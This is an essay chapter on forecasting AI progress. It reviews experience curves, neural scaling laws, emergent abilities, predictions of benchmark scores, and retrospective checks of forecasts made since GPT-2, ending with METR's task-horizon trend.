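Even with a good unit, a forecaster has to decide whether to plot progress against time or against effort. In 1936 Theodore Wright found that airplanes became cheaper by a constant percentage each time the total number produced doubled. Economists call this an experience curve, or Wright's law, and it has since appeared in many industries.

In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) extended the backtesting method to Wright's law, using data on 51 products and technologies. They found that forecasts based on production and forecasts based on time tended to be about equally accurate, because total production of many goods grows exponentially. If total production doubles every two years, a cost that falls by 20 percent with each doubling also falls by 20 percent every two years, so the data cannot show whether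 the cost depends on production or on time.

The two forecasts differ when production growth changes. If cumulative production doubles every two years, it doubles ten times in twenty years, and the cost falls to 0.8¹⁰, or 11 percent, of its original level. If growth slows and each doubling takes four years, production doubles only five times, and the cost falls to 33 percent under Wright's law. Extrapolating the cost trend over time would still give 11 percent. Lafond and colleagues showed that irregular growth in production makes it easier to measure how cost responds to production, but production in their data had mostly grown too smoothly to help. They also assumed in their tests that the forecaster knew future production, which nobody does in practice.

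The same ambiguity affects AI. By one count that Davidson cites, the number of peer-reviewed AI papers published each year rose from 10,319 to 88,429 over twenty years, and the computing power used in the largest systems also grew quickly. A chart of AI progress over those years therefore reflects increasing effort as well as the passage of time. If ability depends mainly on effort, forecasting AI in 2039 requires forecasting how much money and computing power people will put into it. To separate the effects of time and effort, researchers have to compare systems from about the same time that differ mainly in how much effort went into them.

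## Predicting larger models from smaller ones

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al., 2019), the paper that introduced GPT-2, compares four models of different sizes but nearly the same design, all trained on the same collection of web pages. The largest was GPT-2, and the smallest was the same size as GPT-2's predecessor. The paper tests all four on tasks for which they had no special training. One task was to predict the last word of passages from LAMBADA, where people can guess that word only after reading a good deal of what comes before it. Another was to predict the text of Wikipedia articles, scored by perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely words.

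| Parameters | LAMBADA, last words correct | Perplexity on Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 46.0% | 37.5 |
| 345 million | 55.5% | 26.4 |
| 762 million | 60.1% | 22.1 |
| 1,542 million | 63.2% | 17.5 |

Radford and colleagues described the improvement as "log-linear", meaning that each doubling in model size adds about the same amount. This was only roughly true on LAMBADA, where accuracy rose by about 6 points per doubling between the two smallest models, then by 4, then by 3. The logarithm of perplexity fell more steadily, by about 0.23 per doubling, then 0.16, then 0.23. The paper therefore gave readers in 2019 a rate of improvement as well as a level of performance, but the rate was per doubling in size, not per year.

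Rosenblatt had also shown that a larger perceptron would do better, but only at telling one kind of shape from another. Predicting the next word is a much broader task. The word may depend on grammar, arithmetic, who won an election or what a character in a story wants, so a model can keep improving for a long time and gain other abilities as it does.

### The power law of 2020

A year later, a group at OpenAI that included four of the GPT-2 researchers measured the slope properly in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020). They trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on up to 23 billion tokens of web text, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. They scored each model by its loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large amount of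 text the model had not seen. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

They found that the loss followed a simple formula, called a power law:

*L* = (*C*₀ / *C*)^*α*

- *L* is the loss.
- *C* is the training compute, assuming that the developers divide it in the best way between a larger model and more text. The unit is the petaflop-day, which is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations.
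- *C*₀ is a constant, about 3.1 × 10⁸ petaflop-days. Its value depends on how the developers split text into tokens, so it has no deeper meaning.
- *α* is the exponent, about 0.050, which determines how quickly the loss falls.

If compute grows a thousandfold, the loss falls by 29 percent, because 1000^−0.05 is 0.71. The formula gives a loss of 2.66 with one petaflop-day and 1.88 with a thousand, which means the typical probability that the model assigns to the correct next token rises from 7 to 15 percent. Halving the loss would take 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveyed the literature and found that nearly all studies that fit a formula of this kind report an exponent close to 0.05.

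Whether 29 percent is a large improvement depends on how low the loss can go. Nobody can predict every word that someone else will write, so even a perfect model would have some loss. Kaplan and colleagues guessed very tentatively that the lowest possible loss might be about 1.7. If so, the avoidable part of the loss falls from 0.96 to 0.18 in the example above, a drop of 81 percent. They suggested that this avoidable part might be a more meaningful measure, and that even a small decrease in it could noticeably improve what a model can do.

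The formula held over eight orders of magnitude of compute, and the details of the network made surprisingly little difference. A model with 6 wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrow layers and a similar number of parameters. But the network's basic design did matter. An LSTM, an older type of network, did as well as a transformer on tokens near the start of a passage but worse on later ones. The formula therefore links weak systems to stronger ones built in the same way, a link the forecasts of the 1950s lacked, but it may not hold for other designs.

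Kaplan and colleagues had no theory to explain the law, and they warned that without one "it's difficult to determine in what circumstances" their formulas "can be trusted". In this respect the law is more like Wright's law for airplanes than like the physics that distinguishes flying from leaving the atmosphere.

### Where the first law went wrong

The 2020 paper predicted where its own formulas would fail. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers with more compute should spend most of it on larger models and increase the amount of training text only slowly. But they had also measured how low the loss can go with a limited amount of text. If text grows as slowly as they recommended, this limit falls more slowly than the loss predicted from compute, so the two formulas eventually contradict each other. They estimated that this would happen at roughly 10,000 petaflop-days of compute,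 give or take a factor of ten, and described that point as many orders of magnitude away. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced later the same year, used about 3,600 petaflop-days.

The mistake was mainly in the advice about how much text to use. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and found that model size and the amount of text should grow equally fast. With a thousand times the compute, Kaplan's rule gives a model about 155 times larger and 6.5 times as much text, while Hoffmann's rule makes both about 32 times larger. If text grows this quickly, the limit it sets on the loss falls almost as fast as the compute law requires, even with Kaplan's exponents, so the contradiction nearly disappears.

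Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher. It was trained on four times as much text, so the two models took the same amount of compute. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, it scored 67.5 percent, more than 7 points above Gopher. This is partly reassuring for forecasters, because the loss did keep falling smoothly. But for two years the leading laboratories relied on an incorrect detail of the law and so built models that were too large for the amount of text they were trained on.

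Predictions based on small models can easily go wrong. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, attribute this to the settings that researchers choose before training, such as how far to adjust the parameters at each step. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on models of up to 268 million. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they found no scaling law. With 64, they found one that predicted poorly, and they needed 256 for accurate predictions. Larger models are less sensitive to these settings. About 8 percent of the combinations came close to the best achievable loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28 percent at 134 million.

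An early system may be weak partly because nobody has found the right settings, which is a reason not to read too much into its failures. Lourie and colleagues also caution that extrapolating the loss compounds small errors. If the true exponent were 0.06 instead of 0.05, a thousandfold increase in compute would leave 66 percent of the loss instead of 71 percent, a minor difference. A trillionfold increase would leave 19 percent instead of 25 percent.

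### The test on GPT-4

OpenAI tested the method on a much larger model. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two predictions based on smaller models that the company had trained in a similar way.

The first prediction was of GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own computer code, which the company had kept out of the training text. OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction, which was very accurate, shortly after GPT-4's training began and without using any partial results.

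The second forecast was of an ability, writing short programs. OpenAI used models with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve the problems in HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems that each involve writing a Python function. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by how well the smaller models did on them. It published the result for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate, and reported that the forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

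The method worked because the smaller models could occasionally solve the problems. Researchers can measure a success rate of one in a thousand and watch it rise to one in a hundred and one in ten, but they have nothing to extrapolate if a model never succeeds. OpenAI therefore restricted the formula to problems that every model in the comparison solved at least once, given enough attempts. This excluded the 15 hardest problems, which would also be the most informative about new abilities.

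The test is a real advance on the early forecasts, since nobody could have calculated from the Logic Theorist how many theorems a program with 10,000 times the computing power would prove. But outsiders have to take much of it on trust, because OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size, training compute or training details, and announced the predictions only after it knew the results. Sarma and colleagues consider scaling laws one of the few informative inputs to forecasts, but they also call for independent tests of the forecasting models built on them.

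Converting the ratios into years requires an assumption about how quickly compute grows. If the largest training runs quadruple every year, a factor of 1,000 takes about five years and a factor of 10,000 takes between six and seven. At that pace, a twenty-year forecast would have to extend the law by a factor of about a trillion.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

Researchers can't tell from a falling loss which abilities a model will have. Kaplan and colleagues compared the falling loss to economic growth, which can be smooth for decades without indicating which technologies will come next. They thought it quite possible that smooth improvement in the loss would hide sudden changes in what models could do.

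In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They compared several families of models, including GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla, and concluded that nobody can predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. According to a later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), the paper's appendix lists 137 emergent abilities. If they were right, a forecaster who predicted the loss perfectly still could not foresee the abilities that matter most.

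In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose a model has to give a ten-digit answer and gets credit only if every digit is right. If its chance of getting each digit right rises steadily from 50 to 70 to 90 percent, its chance of getting all ten right goes from 0.1 to 2.8 to 35 percent. The ability seems to appear suddenly, even though the model was improving steadily. When Schaeffer's team rescored the results with measures that give partial credit, they found mostly smooth curves. They accepted that some genuine jumps might exist, according to the summary of their work in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025).

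Their explanation does not cover every case. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues tested partly trained models on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam. They measured the percentage of correct answers, the probability the model gave to the correct answer, and the size of its errors. The last two measures give partial credit, yet all three started to improve only when the loss fell below a certain threshold. The 2025 paper on small transformers also found sudden changes in measures without a cutoff, including word length and vocabulary, though these are far from useful abilities.

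Both sides can be right about different tasks, but forecasters face much the same practical problem either way. If Schaeffer and his colleagues are right about a task, someone could have predicted the ability by measuring how often smaller models get each step right, such as each digit of a calculation. That requires knowing what the steps are, which is easy for arithmetic but hard for running a company or doing original research. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that the dispute is partly over what should count as mastering a task, and for most practical purposes a calculation with one wrong digit is a failure.

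If Du and colleagues are right, a forecaster needs to know the threshold at which an ability appears. Researchers can measure it once some model has crossed it, and can then predict roughly when other models will. They have no such measurement for an ability that no model has yet shown, and human-level AI would require many such abilities.

### Can anyone predict benchmark scores?

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined how often the smooth cases occur. It covered 46 downstream tasks (the ones people want a model to do, as opposed to predicting text) from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. On 18 of them, or 39 percent, performance improved smoothly as the loss fell and followed a simple formula closely enough to extrapolate. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped, followed no trend or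 was too noisy to interpret.

The trends also changed with the details of the experiment. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used, and three showed different trends in the two studies. On a test of common sense, performance rose and fell in one group's models but followed a clean scaling law in the other's. In another comparison, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which of two training datasets appeared better.

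The 39 percent figure probably makes prediction look harder than it is. In one of the three conflicting cases, Lourie and colleagues found that a task had no visible trend because the models in that study covered too narrow a range of losses. They also wrote that better methods might overcome the difficulties. But a forecaster in 2019 would have had the same problem, because they would have had only a handful of small models and could not have known which tasks would belong to the 39 percent.

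A group at Apple soon reported much better results. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks. Earlier researchers had usually predicted the loss from the compute and then the score from the loss, which lets errors build up in two stages. Krajewski and colleagues predicted the score directly. If *Q* is the fraction of correct answers, adjusted for guessing, their formula is

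−log *Q* = *A* / *C*^*α*

where *A* and *α* are different for each benchmark. They fitted it to the smaller runs and used it to predict the larger ones, with an average error of about 2 percentage points. The largest error was 5.6 points, on a set of grade-school math problems.

These two studies conflict less than they seem to from their titles. Krajewski and colleagues chose popular benchmarks, controlled the training themselves and left out results less than 5 points above guessing. They also predicted scores only for models with at most 6.7 times the compute of those used to fit the predictions. If compute quadruples every year, they were forecasting less than a year and a half ahead. Under good conditions, developers can predict the next model's scores on familiar tests quite well, which helps them plan a training run but doesn't give them a twenty-year forecast.

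*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a neural network trained on the records of many earlier training runs instead of a single formula, because performance improves steadily on some tasks, levels off on others and gets worse on others. The network's predictions for 66 tasks were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. The network can recognize patterns that have occurred before, but it needs the model's earlier scores on the task.

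Most methods of this kind need smaller models that already score above chance. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports that nobody had tested the earlier approaches on hard reasoning tasks such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming. These tasks are closer to what human-level AI would have to do than the grade-school problems and general-knowledge quizzes whose scores the formulas predict well.

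### Training models to reason

Language models' progress in hard reasoning also came from a change in method, not just from predicting text with more compute. GPT-4 scored 30 out of 150 on the AMC 10, an American mathematics contest for high school students. Each of its 25 questions has five possible answers and a correct one earns six points, so guessing would score 30 on average. Little more than two years later, language models reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

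In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. Developers train such models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. The model attempts a problem many times, and a program checks each final answer against the known one, or runs the model's code to see whether it works. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of steps that led to correct answers. Users can also let the model work for longer, which takes more computing power and often gives a better answer.

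The 2020 law does not describe either change. In its formula, *C* is the compute used to learn from text, and *L* is the error in predicting text. Reinforcement learning trains a model to give correct answers, which may have little effect on that error. The formula does not include the compute a model uses while answering.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence of how much such changes matter. They collected scores for about 7,000 models on six benchmarks to estimate how well a model can do after all its later training, given the amount of compute used for its initial training on text. For each benchmark, they drew a curve that 98 percent of the models fell below, then checked whether it held for models from the next few months. On four of the six benchmarks, including tests of graduate-level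 science and general knowledge, the old curve still fitted, with an error of less than 2 percentage points in the share of models below it. In mathematics, newer models kept beating the curve, so results for the same amount of compute were still improving.

The stability on the four benchmarks is less impressive than it sounds, because each forecast covered only about three months and these periods ended in March 2025. Reinforcement learning can't explain all the progress in mathematics, because the curve was furthest off for models from the summer of 2024, most of which came out before o1. Better training text and other improvements probably account for part of the gain. Zhang and colleagues found no clear evidence that leading models' scores on a 2025 mathematics contest were due to having seen the problems in advance.

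### Did the extrapolation succeed?

AI kept improving after 2024, roughly in line with the trend from GPT-2. People disagree about how strongly this supports extrapolation as a forecasting method.

One view is that the trend continued. Reinforcement learning is an old idea, and researchers had known since 2022 that models do better when they write out their working. On this view, these methods became powerful because the underlying models had become good enough to use them. Reinforcement learning can improve a model only if the model sometimes solves the problem, because otherwise it earns no rewards to learn from. The results of Krajewski and colleagues fit this account. They measured how often at least one of several attempts at a programming problem succeeded, and found that the benefit of extra attempts also followed a power law. Models trained with more compute gained more from each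 increase in the number of attempts. Similarly, transistors kept getting cheaper through many changes of method, and someone could extend that trend without foreseeing each change.

The other view is that a new idea arrived in time. The 2020 law implies steeply diminishing returns, since each further 29 percent reduction in loss requires another thousandfold increase in compute. If developers had only kept training larger models on more text, progress in mathematics might have been much slower, and the people who extended the trend would have looked overconfident. In the terms used earlier, they had assumed that only grind remained, but the field also needed some insight. Zhang's results for mathematics support this view, because scores rose even when the compute used on text stayed the same.

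The second view seems closer to the truth for mathematics and programming, and the first for general knowledge, where models trained only on text already come close to the best scores that Zhang and colleagues found for their level of compute. Settling the matter completely would require knowing what would have happened if no one had made reasoning training work. But even on the first view, predicting the progress that followed the 2020 law required both the law and the assumption that researchers would keep finding good uses for larger models. That assumption held for the first few years after GPT-2. For a twenty-year forecast to work, it must hold for several more periods of that length, and one success doesn't show how often it will.

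### Twenty years of growing inputs

Even if the scaling law holds, training larger models depends on having enough compute. The compute used in the largest training run can't quadruple every year for twenty years, because that would multiply it by about a trillion.

Suppose, for illustration, that the largest run costs $10 billion and draws one gigawatt of electricity, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. If both grow a hundredfold, the run costs $1 trillion, nearly 1 percent of what the world economy produces in a year, and draws 100 gigawatts, about 3 percent of the world's electricity generation. It is hard to imagine a single project growing much beyond that unless AI has already transformed the economy. Suppose also that the number of operations a chip can do per dollar and per watt doubles every two years. Over twenty years, that would multiply the computation in the largest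 run by about another 1,000.

Together, these assumptions allow compute to grow by a factor of 100,000, which is ten million times less than the trillionfold increase. According to the 2020 law, this growth would reduce the loss by 44 percent, ignoring the floor. If compute quadrupled every year at first, spending would reach the trillion-dollar limit in less than five years, and after that compute could grow only as fast as chips improved. The rate of progress measured during those first years would therefore be a poor guide to progress over the following fifteen.

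A lack of money may slow the growth of compute long before a shortage of electricity does. Sarma and colleagues treat investment as a useful signal about AI progress, because investors are making informed bets with their own money. But investors will keep increasing their spending only while they expect the models to earn it back, so a few disappointing years could slow the growth of compute.

Text is an even tighter limit. Under Hoffmann's rule, developers should use about 20 tokens of text for each parameter, so a run of 10²⁷ operations would need about 58 trillion tokens. If compute grows by a factor of 100,000, text has to grow by the square root of that, about 316, to 18 quadrillion tokens. At 1.4 tokens per word, that is about 1.6 million words from every person alive, or more than a dozen long books each.

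People have not written nearly that much text. Developers can show a model the same text several times, use video and sound, or train on text written by other models, though this last option risks the decline in quality that Bergstrom and West described. Reinforcement learning is another way around the limit, because the model produces its own reasoning and needs only problems with answers that a program can check. Mathematics and programming have plenty of such problems. It is much harder to write a program that checks whether someone has managed a team well or chosen a promising research question, and the only reliable test of such decisions may take years.

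## GPT-2 as a test case

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, so we can now check more than seven years of any twenty-year forecast starting from that date. A careful observer at the time could have predicted a good deal about the next model but very little about dates. Radford and colleagues had shown that larger versions of the same network did better, and some of GPT-2's skills were a surprise. It could translate French into English, though badly, even though they had filtered most non-English pages out of the training text and left only about 10 megabytes of French. It was reasonable to expect a larger model to translate better and pick up more such unexpected skills. But nobody could tell from the paper how soon anyone would build that model, or how many further increases in size would improve results.

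### First reactions

GPT-2's best-known sample is an invented news story about scientists who find unicorns in the Andes. Sarah Constantin's *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* (2019) examines it line by line. The scientists name the unicorns after their distinctive horn, but the next sentence gives the animals four horns, and a later one suggests that unicorns came from humans breeding with unicorns. Someone who skims the story notices none of this. Another GPT-2 sample in the essay makes a first-step argument about systems like GPT-2, with the phrase "the first step in the direction of developing large NLP [natural language processing] systems."

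Some researchers thought GPT-2 was getting too much attention. IEEE Spectrum's *For centuries people dreamed of a machine that can produce language* quotes a tweet in which the machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton called the technology "unremarkable". He was right about the method, since the transformer was two years old and next-word prediction was much older. But the ordinary method made GPT-2 a better basis for a forecast, because anyone with enough money could scale it up, while a clever trick might not have improved any further.

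The blogger Scott Alexander was optimistic in "GPT-2 As Step Toward General Intelligence" (2019). He thought that intelligence is largely a matter of prediction, so a program that gets better at predicting text should acquire other abilities. Later models have largely confirmed this. However, he gave no date, so his claim would also have been consistent with decades of slow progress. A forum post from the same year, *Implications of GPT-2*, made an even weaker claim. Its writer "wouldn't be surprised" if a future version helped to solve the central problems of AI safety, which is compatible with any outcome.

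The psychologist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of neural networks, reached the opposite conclusion in "GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence" (2020). He gave GPT-2 simple prompts and published its mistakes. Given a prompt in which two of six frogs left a log and three others joined, GPT-2 gave the new total as seventeen. Given one about clothes left at the dry cleaner's, it gave their location as "my mom's house". Marcus concluded that the approach itself was at fault and that researchers should invest in different ones.

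Marcus's observations were accurate, but the forecast they implied was mostly wrong. Larger networks of the same kind answered most such questions within a few years. Marcus can fairly reply that current systems are no longer pure text predictors, because they also rely on reinforcement learning and outside tools. But those systems are still built around the networks he thought researchers should move away from.

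Another skeptic made a more specific forecast in *larger language models may disappoint you*, an essay written after GPT-3. It predicted that future models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-2 was not. People would build wonderful things with them, but the models would stay weak at abstract reasoning, and what reasoning they had would achieve little. The forecast about reasoning had clearly failed by July 2025, when language models reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The author could point out that the essay was about making models larger, and that training on problems with checkable answers produced much of the improvement. That defends part of the argument, but the prediction about what people would see was still wrong.

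### What GPT-3 added

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters, about 117 times as many as GPT-2. It could learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt, without further training. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that researchers might reach human-level AI mainly by training simple networks at much greater scale.

GPT-3 surprised Gwern. Several earlier models had led him to think that the gains from scaling were already shrinking, and that it might be hard to justify going beyond 100 billion parameters. After GPT-3 kept to the old curve, he predicted that models with trillions of parameters would be possible and useful. He also guessed from the graphs that models would solve benchmarks such as WinoGrande, a large set of pronoun puzzles, by the time they reached 10 trillion parameters. GPT-4 scored 87.5 percent on WinoGrande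 in 2023, compared with about 94 percent for people. This fits his guess, but OpenAI never published the model's size.

Gwern's essay includes two admissions that matter more here than his successes. He asked whether anyone had predicted, in numbers, that these abilities would appear where they did, and answered, "Not that I know of." He also said he didn't know what larger models would learn, and knew of nobody who did. The long-range forecast that impressed him most was Moravec's from 1998, which put affordable computers with the power of a human brain in the 2020s. Moravec made it by extending a trend in hardware, without using an early AI system.

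Gwern also overstated the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3. He put GPT-2's loss at 3.3 and GPT-3's at 1.73, and concluded that GPT-3 had roughly halved it, but the first figure uses base-2 logarithms and the second uses natural logarithms. In natural logarithms GPT-2's loss is about 2.3, so GPT-3 reduced it by only a quarter. His formula gives a loss of 1.24 after another thousandfold increase in compute, a fall of 28 percent. He presented this as a smaller step than the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but it would be slightly larger.

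Gwern also misjudged how organizations would behave. In 2020 he thought it unlikely that many would change their research plans, let alone start an arms race, but in a note added in 2025 he conceded that roughly such a race had followed. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), he predicted that large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. OpenAI released ChatGPT six months later, and he now calls this his most important wrong prediction. His predictions about technology were better. In the same essay, he predicted that AI would next learn to generate video and suggested that automated theorem proving might be close to a sudden improvement.

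### A forecast in orders of magnitude

In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Finnveden (2020) made a more exact forecast. OpenAI had tested eight sizes of GPT-3 on dozens of benchmarks. Finnveden sorted the benchmarks into 11 categories, such as translation, arithmetic and reading comprehension, and rescaled each score so that 0 meant guessing and 1 meant the best achievable result. He then plotted the scores against each model's loss, extended the curves, and used a scaling law to estimate how much compute future models would need to reach each loss.

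He extended most of the curves with both a straight line and an S-shaped curve. The straight line probably reaches the top too early, since progress tends to slow near a perfect score. The S-shaped curve allows for this slowing, but nobody can tell where it will bend when the data cover only its lower half. With either one, near-perfect scores were at least three orders of magnitude of compute away. He thought five or six orders of magnitude would more likely than not be enough, at a cost of $100 billion to $1 trillion in 2020 prices. Better methods and cheaper chips might cut this to between $1 billion and $10 billion within five to ten years.

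Progress was faster than this. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in training, roughly 70 times as many as GPT-3. Finnveden had written that he would be somewhat surprised if a hundredfold increase were enough for near-perfect scores. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the score for picking the right ending to a short description rose from 79 to 95 percent, about the human level. The score on questions that require arithmetic with facts from a paragraph rose from 37 to 81 percent, still well below people. A roughly 70-fold increase therefore produced most of the improvement needed for near-perfect scores, though not all.

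Part of the difference comes from the scaling law, since Finnveden had to use the one from 2020. *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*, his later update adding Google's PaLM model to the graphs, noted that Hoffmann's corrected law would have predicted faster progress. He had also allowed for methods becoming ten to a hundred times more efficient within five years, and an improvement at the low end of that range would account for much of the rest of the difference.

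Finnveden expected near-perfect scores on these tests to be enough to automate many tasks in customer service, office assistance and routine programming, though he thought companies might take years to make the change. He doubted that any score would provide much direct evidence that a model could make long plans or come up with new scientific ideas. Although his forecast had a clear unit and a measured slope, it therefore fell well short of predicting human-level AI.

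### Five years as a story

In August 2021 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", which describes how he thought each year from 2022 to 2026 might go. Collier (2026) went through it with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He expected a wave of excitement about chatbots in 2023, with revenue high enough to repay training costs of more than $100 million. He also expected models to write notes to themselves before answering, and teams of models to check one another's work by 2025. He foresaw American limits on chip exports to China, but he expected them in 2024 and they came in 2022.

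Other parts of the story did not happen. New chip factories were supposed to ease the shortage by 2024, but most were late. Kokotajlo expected AI propaganda to split the internet into separate systems for rival political groups, and he now thinks he was basically wrong about this. He also expected developers to turn chatbots into agents by training them on games such as Diplomacy, but they used mathematics, programming and web research instead. He told Collier that he had simply asked what the obvious next step was after each technology, and that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

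*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) grades every checkable claim the essay made about 2022 to 2024:

| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

Of 35 claims, 19 were right, 9 partly right and 7 wrong. The grader spent about an hour on the scores and relied mostly on intuition, so the totals are rough. The share of correct claims fell from 78 percent for the first year to 44 percent for the third, as one would expect when each year of a story depends on the year before. The grader also had the impression that claims about technology did better than claims about society, and that Kokotajlo had been too cautious about what the models could do.

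This is an impressive record, but people now discuss the essay partly because it did well. In *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), Alexander, who had helped write Kokotajlo's next scenario, wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right" before listing several things he got wrong. Nobody knows how many similar stories from 2021 have been forgotten. Bold forecasts about AI also fail. *2025 in AI predictions* records a forecast that a model would score 75 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, by the end of 2025. The best score it found was 37.2 percent. Kokotajlo told Collier that some people at OpenAI and Anthropic had expected human-level AI by now.

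A contest avoids this kind of selection because the organizers record everyone's forecasts before anyone knows the result. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned one that paid experienced forecasters for accuracy. One question was about MATH, a benchmark of problems from high school mathematics competitions, on which the best model then scored about 7 percent. The forecasters' combined prediction was 12.7 percent by June 2022 and 52 percent by June 2025. By June 2022 a Google model called Minerva had scored 50.3 percent, nearly the level predicted for 2025.

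The forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, predicting 57 percent when Chinchilla scored 67.5. Progress was slightly slower than they expected on a test of whether image classifiers can resist deliberate distortions. Their largest error by far was on mathematical reasoning, where Google had trained its model on technical text and taken the most common answer from many attempts at each problem. Few people would have predicted those methods by extrapolating from earlier scores.

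### From GPT-2 to a measured trend

None of these forecasts put GPT-2 and its successors on one scale that could last for many years. METR, a nonprofit organization that tests what AI systems can do, built such a scale later. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. It measures a model's task time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. METR finds it in four steps:

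1. Skilled professionals do the tasks against the clock, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If nobody has finished a task, a researcher estimates how long it would take.
2. Each model attempts each task, typically eight times, and either passes or fails.
3. METR fits a curve to each model's results, with shorter tasks at one end and longer ones at the other. The point where the curve crosses 50 percent is the model's horizon.
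4. METR plots the logarithm of the horizon against the model's release date and draws a straight line. The slope gives the time in which the horizon doubles.

The shortest tasks take people a few seconds, such as picking the shell script from a list of four file names. The longest take more than 20 hours. According to the formula in METR's March 2026 analysis, which is written here in a slightly simpler form, the chance that a model completes a task is

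*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

where *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. The length of task that the model completes 80 percent of the time is *h* divided by 4^(1/*β*).

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes. Its 80 percent horizon was a little over one hour, which implies that *β* was about 0.6. With those values, the curve gives the model an 82 percent chance of success on a one-hour task and a 40 percent chance on a 24-hour task. Even on a one-minute task, the model would fail about one time in fifty.

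The horizon measures how much human work a model can replace, not how long the model can run on its own. Models usually finish a task much faster than people do. METR's January 2026 note on the method's limits adds that a horizon of several hours does not mean people can hand every task of that length to the model. Some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98 percent of the time.

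### How much GPT-2 matters to the slope

GPT-2's horizon is about two seconds. Between its announcement and the release of Opus 4.6, nearly seven years later, the horizon grew by a factor of about 21,600. That is 14.4 doublings, or one every 5.8 months. Two seconds is an uncertain figure, because it comes from the simplest tasks in the collection, and METR's note mentions 0.5 and 3 seconds as possible alternatives. The effect of each change on the doubling time is easy to calculate:

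| GPT-2's horizon | Opus 4.6's horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 11 h 59 min | 5.8 months |
| 0.5 seconds | 11 h 59 min | 5.1 months |
| 3 seconds | 11 h 59 min | 6.1 months |
| 2 seconds | 7 h 11 min | 6.1 months |

The last row uses METR's value for Opus 4.6 excluding all tasks with public descriptions. At these rates, a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, would come 19 to 23 months after Opus 4.6. A sixfold uncertainty about GPT-2 therefore moves the date by less than four months. Moderate errors in measuring either model make little difference because the two are so far apart in ability and seven years apart in time.

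GPT-2 now marks one end of the trend in task horizons, but in 2019 there was no trend to extrapolate. Even an observer who knew then that GPT-2's horizon was exactly two seconds could not have used that figure to tell how fast horizons would grow. If they doubled every year, the best model of early 2026 would manage tasks of about four minutes, compared with 17 years if they doubled every three months. The actual figure was about 12 hours.

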